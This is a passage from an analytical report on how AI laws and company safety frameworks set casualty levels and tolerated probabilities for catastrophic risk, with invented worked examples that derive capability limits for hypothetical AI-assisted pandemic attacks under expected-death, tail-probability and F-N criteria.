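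HSE's 2001 limit for British industry also starts at 50, but it counts only deaths. HSE set a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, whereas California's law refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk without giving a probability or a period of time. A court could read "material" as a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or of one in a million. For an attack that would kill 10 million people, the first reading would allow up to 100,000 expected deaths a year and the second only 10.

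While the bill was before the legislature, its casualty level fell from more than 100 people, in an early California Assembly analysis, to more than 50 in a later one. When HSE lowered its level from 500 deaths to 50 and kept the frequency the same, its limit became ten times stricter. California's change brought smaller incidents within the law, but nobody can calculate how much stricter the law became, because the bill didn't specify a frequency.

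California's SB 53 uses its casualty level to determine which risks a large developer has to address in a published safety framework, whereas a tail-probability criterion uses the level as part of a limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million. But Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no limit common to all companies, so the state cannot penalise a developer for exceeding one. If a framework accepted a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe, its developer would not violate it by running a 1 in 200 chance.

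New York's RAISE Act originally counted harm to 100 or more people and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That phrase helped decide whether a developer was responsible for a harm and did not limit the harm's probability. New York amended the act in 2026 to align it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anterola and colleagues give a threshold of more than 50 people for both states.

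The European Union leaves the choice of harm measure to developers. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a document they can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must define tiers of risk based on what its models can do, and may add estimates of risk. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that decision. The Code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harms, which can be in words or numbers. It sets no casualty level or tolerated probability, so a signatory could adopt a limit on expected deaths, a tail-probability criterion, an F-N line, or none of these.

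### What do the companies say?

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The pledge, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), lets companies base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Most of the companies chose capabilities. Some also describe the harm they want to prevent, and a few quantify it.

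The table compares the laws and the Code with four company frameworks. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, it uses the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Text | Harm that counts | Tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Below a "foreseeable and material" risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Aligned with California | Aligned with California |
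| EU Code of Practice | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Below a "non-trivial" risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harm at "severe scale" | None stated |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | For its upper biological threshold, damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19 | No "significant increase in likelihood" |

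A tail-probability criterion has two parts, a casualty level K and a tolerated probability p₀. The two American laws and xAI specify K but not p₀. OpenAI does roughly the same, though its "thousands" could mean 2,000 people or 9,000. Most companies specify neither. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies and credit only OpenAI, xAI and the coding start-up Magic with putting even an approximate number on the harm.

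Even companies that give a number apply it to only some of their risks. The level in xAI's framework covers attacks with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company defines no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind says it attaches no explicit criteria for acceptable risk to its thresholds for misaligned models, because those thresholds are still exploratory.

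Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to expected deaths. Its biological threshold applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This could mean that the average harm is severe, or that the model makes a severe event more likely. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people, which would be among the worst events in history. The average is 1,000 additional deaths a year. Because the threshold includes no number, readers cannot tell whether "severe" refers to that average or to the attack's full death toll.

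Anthropic's upper threshold refers to Covid-19, but the pandemic's death toll is about 7 million by official counts and perhaps three times that by estimates of excess deaths. The company has also found its own wording hard to apply. In documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026 and quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" give significant help towards novel chemical and biological weapons if one reads the threshold literally. It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because such a reading did not match the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text. With a tolerated probability, somebody would still have had to estimate how much the help mattered, but could have compared the resulting risk with a stated limit.

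OpenAI filters risks by likelihood in one respect, when it decides which dangers to track. It asks whether a harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Like Rescher's rule for dismissing remote possibilities, the plausibility test either admits a scenario or excludes it. OpenAI does not say whether an admitted scenario with a one in ten chance should be treated differently from one with a one in ten thousand chance.

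### A score of 10% at best

SaferAI, the French non-profit where Stelling and colleagues carried out their review, scored each framework on 65 criteria. One was whether the company expresses its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability, and none did. Meta, OpenAI and Magic each received 10% on this criterion, the score for barely acknowledging a subject. OpenAI received it for quantifying severe harm, although it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Meta received it because it said it hoped its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

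Companies scored higher when the reviewers accepted a description in words. Meta scored 75% for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI scored 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. When the reviewers combined all their criteria for setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

Two other companies use measures that resemble an average. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. A company can use these methods to rank dangers internally, but a regulator cannot infer from a score of, say, 12 out of 27 how many people might die. The reviewers also found that NVIDIA did not seem to connect its scores to particular scenarios.

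The review has some limits as evidence. SaferAI develops quantitative risk models, and its criteria reflect a belief that companies should publish a numerical tolerance. The reviewers read only the published frameworks, so a company with private estimates would get no credit for them. They assessed Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. A strict reading of the criterion would also favour a limit on expected harm over a tail-probability criterion, which states a severity and a probability without multiplying them. This did not affect the results, because the reviewers found no tolerance that paired severity with probability in either form.

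### What chance do forecasters give a mass-casualty epidemic?

A tail-probability criterion requires an estimate of the chance that deaths will exceed a threshold. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or about once in 330 years. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. When they also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median fell to 0.4%.

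Most of the specialists did not expect AI to reach that level on the test before 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that a model released in April 2025 already had. So the higher estimate was the more relevant one when the study appeared. Doing well on a test is still weaker evidence of risk than helping someone build a weapon.

The survey estimates the probability that the laws and frameworks leave out, but it doesn't set a limit on it. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, or 1.2 percentage points, would be 1,200 times a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year. Expected deaths are hard to infer from the probability for a single casualty level. At 1.5%, they could be anywhere from about 1,500 to 120 million a year.

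In work described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Luca Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He then estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become. Such an estimate could be used in a backward derivation, because it connects a measurable ability to the probability of a disaster.

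### Averages that look like tail probabilities

The methodology produces a spread of results. For each step of an attack, experts give a best guess and a plausible range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly draws a value for every step and recalculates the risk. The results include the yearly probability of at least one successful incident and the expected harm. According to the paper, they can also be used to state the percentage chance that annual damage will exceed a given sum.

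Such a claim describes uncertainty about the average yearly death toll, which is not quite a tail probability. The simulation's draws reflect only what the experts are unsure about, and leave out the luck that makes one year worse than another. Suppose all the experts are certain that an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding each year and would kill a million people. Every draw then gives 1,000 expected deaths. Someone who read the spread of draws as a forecast of the yearly toll would conclude that there was no chance of more than 100,000 deaths, when the chance is 1 in 1,000. The paper mentions a second layer of simulation that would add the missing luck, but leaves it for later work.

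The probability of at least one successful incident does not have this problem. If analysts count an attack as successful only when it kills at least 100,000 people, that probability is what a tail-probability criterion limits. Its accuracy would still depend on how well the experts judged such rare attacks. According to the paper, the methodology probably underestimates total risk when harm has a fat tail, and the tail should be modelled separately. One reason may be that the methodology describes the size of the harm with a distribution that has a fixed maximum and is fitted to ranges that experts consider plausible. The paper also does not add its scenarios into a total, and it leaves regulators and developers to set the tolerable level.

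Anterola and colleagues calculate a single average for each case and postpone the simulation. Under their illustrative inputs, a publicly accessible model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause an average of $67.9 billion in additional cyber damage a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure they take from SB 53. Safeguards would have to reduce the damage to about 1.5% of the public-access amount to get below $1 billion.

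However, the $1 billion in SB 53 is the damage from a single incident, while the $1 billion in the paper is an average over a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference. The two measures can give opposite answers. A million frauds a year costing $2,000 each add up to $2 billion, twice the reference, although none would count as a catastrophe under SB 53. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion attack adds only $100 million to the average, a tenth of the reference, although the attack would cause 100 times the damage set as SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

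The first kind of disagreement affects their result. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email scams and common malware, where defenders also use AI. If better defences eliminated all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, so public access would still exceed the reference. The total gives little information about how likely a single very large attack is.

### Numbers without a tolerated death toll

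This $1 billion a year is the closest either paper comes to a tolerable level, since Anterola and colleagues describe some ways of releasing a model as above or below their "proposed acceptable-harm range". But they don't derive their proposed threshold for cyberattacks from this figure. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can sometimes complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues say this threshold would stand even if their damage estimates changed, so it is a capability threshold chosen by judgement, with the harm model as supporting evidence.

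The threshold also has a statistical flaw, because a single lucky run can meet it. They try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they name, any success puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

They calculate no expected harm for biological attacks, but they sketch a future rule that would apply if simulations showed at least a 10% chance that a model raised attackers' chance of success by a set ratio, such as a doubling. The added help would have to come at the hardest stages, such as acquiring and releasing the pathogen. This ratio has the weakness that Koessler and colleagues saw in relative increases, because doubling a chance of 1 in 10 million adds far less harm than doubling a chance of 1 in 1,000. For AI systems that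 speed up AI research, the proposed limit is progress at five times the usual rate for three months, which does not measure harm.

Some proposals describe risk thresholds without giving numbers. Raman and colleagues advise governments and companies to compare the likelihood of intolerable outcomes with their severity, and to leave a margin of safety. They do not set the thresholds themselves, and they warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very wide range of plausible values instead of a clear limit. Their list of intolerable risks also includes large-scale discrimination and the erosion of social trust by misinformation, and a death toll would be the wrong measure of these harms.

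*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues in which analysts assign each scenario a severity band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band. Each band spans orders of magnitude, and a table combines the two into one of ten risk levels. This resembles an F-N diagram divided into large squares, except that analysts place each scenario separately and do not add up the frequencies. Several scenarios could therefore each fall in a tolerable square even though their combined frequency would not. A tail-probability limit applied to each scenario has the same loophole.

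## How far does the choice of criterion move a capability limit?

Criteria that set the same capability limit for one kind of pandemic risk can set limits 28 points apart, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, when the distribution of deaths has a fatter tail. When the tail is thinner, one of the criteria stops limiting capability at all. The example is invented because no law or company policy states both a casualty level and a tolerated probability, and nobody has good data for the other inputs. Its scores do not describe any real model, but the arithmetic is general, and a regulator could use it to find which inputs it would most need to get right.

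### An invented hazard

Suppose that once every ten years, on average, a group tries to start a pandemic with the help of an AI model. Its chance of success depends on the model's capability score c through a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − 80)/5))

The midpoint, 80, is the score at which half of all attempts succeed. The scale, 5, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as the score drops below 80. The chance is 1.8% at a score of 60, about 1 in 3,000 at 40 and about 1 in 9 million at 0. At low scores, each increase of about 11.5 points raises the chance of success tenfold.

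A successful attack kills at least 1,000 people. As in the calculations for natural epidemics, deaths follow a Pareto tail that starts at x_m = 1,000, and an attack that would kill more than M people, the severity cap, counts as killing exactly M. The cap is 8 billion, and the tail exponent α is 1.5, 1 or 0.5.

All of these numbers are invented, and so are the limits on harm that follow from them. Anterola and colleagues explain why better numbers are hard to find. For cyberattacks, analysts can compare their estimates of attack volume, success and damage with records of real breaches. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that none of these three quantities can be observed, so nobody can use outcomes to correct a wrong estimate.

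A real derivation would replace the logistic curve with expert judgement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts see about five test tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate the probability that a step of the attack would succeed if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. Analysts then draw a curve through these estimates.

The derivation runs backward from the criterion. Analysts first find the highest yearly frequency of successful attacks, λ, that the criterion permits. With 0.1 attempts a year, the chance of success can then be at most 10λ, and the logistic curve gives the matching score:

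c = 80 + 5 × ln(10λ / (1 − 10λ))

### From a criterion to a permitted frequency

For a limit of D expected deaths a year, λ is D divided by the average number of deaths in a successful attack. For a tail-probability criterion, only a fraction (x_m/K)^α of attacks reach the casualty level K, so the permitted frequency is

λ = p₀ × (K/x_m)^α

where p₀ is the tolerated yearly probability. The severity cap does not appear in this formula, provided that it is above K.

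An F-N line takes one more step, because the hazard has to stay below the line at every number of deaths. Between x_m and M, the frequency of attacks that kill N or more people is λ(x_m/N)^α. Evans and Høj judge a hazard by the largest ratio of its frequency to the line. For the line C/N^a, the ratio at N deaths is

(λ × x_m^α / C) × N^(a − α)

Only the last factor changes with N. If the slope exponent a is smaller than α, the ratio falls as N grows. It is therefore largest at the smallest attack size, x_m, and the hazard passes if λ is at most C/x_m^a. If a is larger than α, the ratio rises with N and is largest at the cap, M, so the hazard passes if λ is at most (C/M^a) × (M/x_m)^α. If the two exponents are equal, the curve runs parallel to the line and the ratio is the same from x_m to M. Values of N outside that range can't change the result, because the curve is flat below x_m while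 the line is falling, and there are no attacks above M.

The point where the ratio is largest, called the binding point, alone determines the limit. For a Pareto hazard, this point is always at one end of the curve. Historical epidemics seem to have a tail exponent below 1, so for a similar hazard the binding point is at the cap under both the British slope of 1 and the Dutch slope of 2. The regulator's decision then depends entirely on how often an attack would kill everybody.

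### Four limits that agree at one exponent

To compare the criteria, suppose a regulator sets each one to permit 10⁻⁴ successful attacks a year when α is 1. One attempt in 1,000 may succeed, which corresponds to a score of 45.5. The average successful attack kills about 16,900 people at this exponent, so the limit on expected deaths is 1.69 a year. One successful attack in 100 kills at least 100,000 people, so the limit on the probability of that many deaths is 10⁻⁶ a year. The constant C in the F-N lines must be 0.1 for a slope exponent of 1 and 8 × 10⁸ for a slope exponent of 2.

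The table gives the highest permitted score, with the permitted frequency of successful attacks in brackets.

| Criterion | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, 1.69 a year | 54.1 (5.6 × 10⁻⁴) | 45.5 (10⁻⁴) | 16.4 (3.0 × 10⁻⁷) |
| Tail probability, 10⁻⁶ for 100,000 deaths | 57.0 (10⁻³) | 45.5 (10⁻⁴) | 33.9 (10⁻⁵) |
| F-N line, slope exponent 1 | 45.5 (10⁻⁴) | 45.5 (10⁻⁴) | 5.7 (3.5 × 10⁻⁸) |
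| F-N line, slope exponent 2 | No limit (0.28) | 45.5 (10⁻⁴) | 5.7 (3.5 × 10⁻⁸) |

The tail-probability limit changes least with α. When α falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the share of attacks that kill at least 100,000 people rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so the permitted frequency of attacks falls by a factor of 100. The average death toll per attack rises by a factor of almost 1,900, so the frequency permitted under the expected-deaths criterion falls by the same factor. At α = 0.5, a model that just met the tail-probability limit would cause about 57 expected deaths a year, 33 times the expected-deaths limit.

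The line with a slope exponent of 1 does not loosen when the tail becomes thinner than α = 1. Its binding point is then the smallest attack, and the frequency of attacks with 1,000 or more deaths does not depend on how thick the tail is. At α = 1.5, a model at the line's limit of 45.5 would cause only 0.3 expected deaths a year. With the fatter tail, the binding point moves to 8 billion deaths and the limit drops by 40 points.

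At α = 1.5, the steeper line permits 0.28 successful attacks a year. Groups make only 0.1 attempts a year, so even a model that guaranteed success would pass, despite causing about 300 expected deaths a year. The steeper line is meant to be risk-averse, but making it agree with the other criteria at α = 1 requires a constant so large that it allows 800 attacks a year with 1,000 or more deaths each. At α = 0.5, the two lines give the same score because they cross at 8 billion deaths and both bind there.

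A regulator could instead make the two lines agree at 1,000 deaths by lowering the steeper line's constant to 100. At α = 1, the steeper line would then permit only about 10⁻¹¹ successful attacks a year, which no model on the scale could meet. Whether a steep line is stricter than a shallow one therefore depends on where they cross as well as on their slopes.

### How much is a point worth?

At α = 0.5, the tail-probability limit and the F-N lines are about 28 points apart, which is a factor of 283 in the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues give a doubling of that chance as an example of a future biological threshold, and a doubling is worth 3.5 points. Changing the criterion can therefore matter as much as a model doubling an attack's chance of success eight times.

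The number of points depends on the invented curve. If its scale were 10 instead of 5, the same difference in frequency would correspond to twice as many points. If attackers made ten times as many attempts, the limits in the table would mostly fall by about 11.5 points. Neither change would alter the ratios between permitted frequencies, so a regulator comparing criteria should look at those ratios first.

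The curve also assumes that a sufficiently capable model could make success almost certain. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. A model may help a lot with planning but much less with laboratory work or releasing the pathogen. These later stages can keep the overall chance of success low however well the model scores.

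Suppose practical obstacles keep an attack's chance of success below 1 in 1,000, so that the logistic curve levels off there. Successful attacks could then never reach 10⁻⁴ a year, and at α = 1.5 none of the four criteria would limit capability. At α = 0.5 all four still would, with limits of 50.9 for expected deaths, 69.0 for the tail probability and 40.3 for both F-N lines. The exponent matters more with these obstacles because it determines whether there is a limit at all.

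Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on such obstacles for long. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may weaken them, and an attacker who fails by one route may have others. A regulator who accepted a high capability limit because of these obstacles would need to monitor whether they still held.

### A small doubt about the tail

For natural epidemics, a 10% chance that α was 0.5 instead of 1.5 raised the average death toll from 3,000 to about 568,000. Assuming the same 10% chance for attacks lowers the capability limit under the expected-deaths criterion from 54.1 to 27.9. It also raises the chance that an attack reaches 100,000 deaths from 0.1% to 1.09%, which lowers the limit under the tail-probability criterion from 57.0 to 45.0. The limit under the F-N line with a slope exponent of 1 drops from 45.5 to 17.2.

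A 10% doubt therefore lowers the capability limit by 26 points under the first criterion, 12 under the second and 28 under the third. If a developer commissioned research that reduced the doubt to 1%, the limit under the expected-deaths criterion would recover only to about 39. The research would be very valuable to the developer, so the developer has a reason to favour analysts who believe in thin tails.

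The regulator could also use the pessimistic exponent instead of averaging over the exponents, which would give the limits in the last column of the table. Koessler and colleagues treat the handling of uncertainty as one of the value judgements behind a risk threshold, along with how to weigh benefits and the cost of safeguards. If the regulator states the tolerated harm but lets the developer choose how to treat α, the developer makes most of the judgement about uncertainty.

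### What if fewer people could die?

The cap of 8 billion is as uncertain as the exponent. An analyst who shares Corral's doubts about the cap might argue that no engineered pathogen could kill more than 100 million people, or even more than a million. The table shows how the permitted score changes at α = 0.5 if the regulator accepts one of these lower caps and keeps the four limits on harm unchanged.

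| Criterion | M = 1 million | M = 100 million | M = 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 38.9 | 27.4 | 16.4 |
| Tail probability | 33.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| F-N line, slope exponent 1 | 28.2 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| F-N line, slope exponent 2 | 74.6 | 38.6 | 5.7 |

Lowering the cap from 8 billion to 100 million makes it 80 times smaller. Under an F-N line that binds at the cap, the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to M^(α − a), so it rises by a factor of 80^0.5, or about 9, for a slope exponent of 1 and 80^1.5, or about 715, for a slope exponent of 2. The permitted frequency also rises about ninefold under the limit on expected deaths, because the average death toll falls from 5.66 million to 631,000. It stays the same under the tail-probability limit, because one attack in ten still kills at least 100,000 people.

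The cap also changes how the criteria rank by strictness. With a cap of 8 billion, the two F-N lines are the strictest, but with a cap of 100 million, the steeper one is the most lenient. A developer held to the steeper line would gain 33 points by persuading the regulator that the largest pandemics are impossible. Records of past attacks could not disprove this claim, because attacks that large have never happened.

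### When capability makes attacks deadlier

So far we have assumed that a higher score only makes an attack more likely to succeed, but it might also make a successful attack worse. Anterola and colleagues cite a distinction between language models, which mainly give people information, and biological design tools, which can affect the pathogen itself. Some companies' upper thresholds are partly about this second kind of danger. Anthropic's, for example, refers to damage far beyond that of Covid-19.

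Suppose a more capable model raises the cap from 1 million deaths to 8 billion, with α still at 0.5. The average successful attack then kills 5.66 million people instead of about 62,000, a 91-fold increase, but the share of attacks that kill at least 100,000 stays at one in ten.

A model with a score of 33 would meet the tail-probability limit under either cap, but expected deaths would rise from about 0.5 a year under the lower cap to 47 under the higher one. The model would meet the expected-deaths limit and the F-N criterion with a slope exponent of 2 only under the lower cap. It would fail the F-N criterion with a slope exponent of 1 under either cap, because the highest score that criterion allows is 28.2 even under the lower cap.

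In practice, the cap would probably rise gradually with the score. The tolerable frequency would then depend on the score, so the analyst could not derive the frequency first and look up the score afterwards. The analyst could instead try successive scores until expected deaths reach the limit. If the cap rose by the same factor with every point, from 1 million at a score of 0 to 8 billion at 100, expected deaths would reach 1.69 a year at a score of 31.7. The worst possible attack at that score would kill about 17 million people.

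The tail-probability criterion could reflect some of this change if the casualty level, K, were higher. With K at 10 million, no attack would count under the lower cap, and one in 100 would count under the higher one. But the regulator would have to know in advance which death tolls the new capability would make possible.

### Extending the British and Dutch lines

The two invented F-N lines are more lenient than those regulators have used. The British line, 10⁻²/N, and the Dutch line, 10⁻³/N², come from decisions about industrial sites, and nobody drew them with billions of deaths in mind. We can still use the rule for the binding point to extend both to the cap.

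At α = 0.5, the British line would permit about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ attacks a year that kill 1,000 or more people, or one in roughly 280 million years. The Dutch line would permit about 4.4 × 10⁻²⁰ a year, or one in 23 billion billion years, which is more than a billion times the age of the universe. Attacks that killed everyone would have to be about 2,800 times rarer.

No model on the invented scale could meet either limit, because even a score of 0 gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ successful attacks a year. With a thinner tail, some models could meet the British line. When α is 1 or more, that line binds at 1,000 deaths and permits 10⁻⁵ attacks a year, which corresponds to a score of 33.9. No model could meet the Dutch line at any value of α, because it allows only 10⁻⁹ accidents a year with 1,000 or more deaths.

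TU Delft describes F-N criteria with cut-offs for probability or consequences, so a regulator could shorten the lines. If the British line stopped at a million deaths, it would permit a score of 16.7 at α = 0.5, but inspectors would be ignoring the larger attacks, which cause 99.5% of expected deaths. If the regulator instead banned any hazard that could kill more than a million people, as Flanders does above 1,000, every model would fail again.

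### Why nobody could check such a limit

To meet the extended British line at α = 0.5, each attempt would need a chance of success below about 1 in 28 million. Even if every attempt failed, analysts would need to observe about 85 million attempts to be 95% confident that the chance is that low, which would take 850 million years at one attempt every ten years. The evidence therefore has to come from an argument about why attacks fail, and that argument may be wrong.

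Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the assessment's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

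If the one-in-a-billion figure were a yearly estimate for AI-assisted attacks, it would by itself meet the extended British line. Including the chance that the estimate is wrong would bring the risk to about 280 times the British limit and 23 trillion times the Dutch one. Lowering the original estimate to one in a trillion would barely change these ratios.

Ord and colleagues support the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw with evidence from scientific publishing. One analysis estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error.

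Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, an unknown flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than estimated, but they argue that this hardly matters for tiny probabilities. An estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, but it can rise by almost 1.

Physicists met the same problem with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that they published no probability that the machine would create a dangerous black hole, but that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The paper objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is far greater than the figure itself. A court could reasonably accept the physicists' reasons for thinking the collider safe, but Mangano's figure would add nothing to them.

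Independent arguments can reduce the chance of error. If two arguments share no assumptions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the remaining risk is one in a billion, which is within the British limit at α = 0.5. Meeting the Dutch limit would take six such arguments. Two such arguments might be possible in particle physics, where theory and the survival of the Moon provide partly separate evidence. Arguments about AI-assisted attacks would probably all rely on the same few studies of how attackers behave and what models can do.

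In such a new field, the chance of a flaw is also likely to be well above 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues separate an argument into its background theory, the specific model and the calculations, and multiply the chances that each is adequate. Suppose analysts are 95% confident that deaths follow a Pareto tail, 90% confident in their model of attackers and 99.9% confident in their arithmetic. The chance that something is wrong is then about 15%. If successful attacks would occur at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year in that case, the possibility of error alone adds about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. That is above every permitted frequency in the first table for α = 0.5, and about 15 times the 10⁻⁵ that the tail-probability limit permits.
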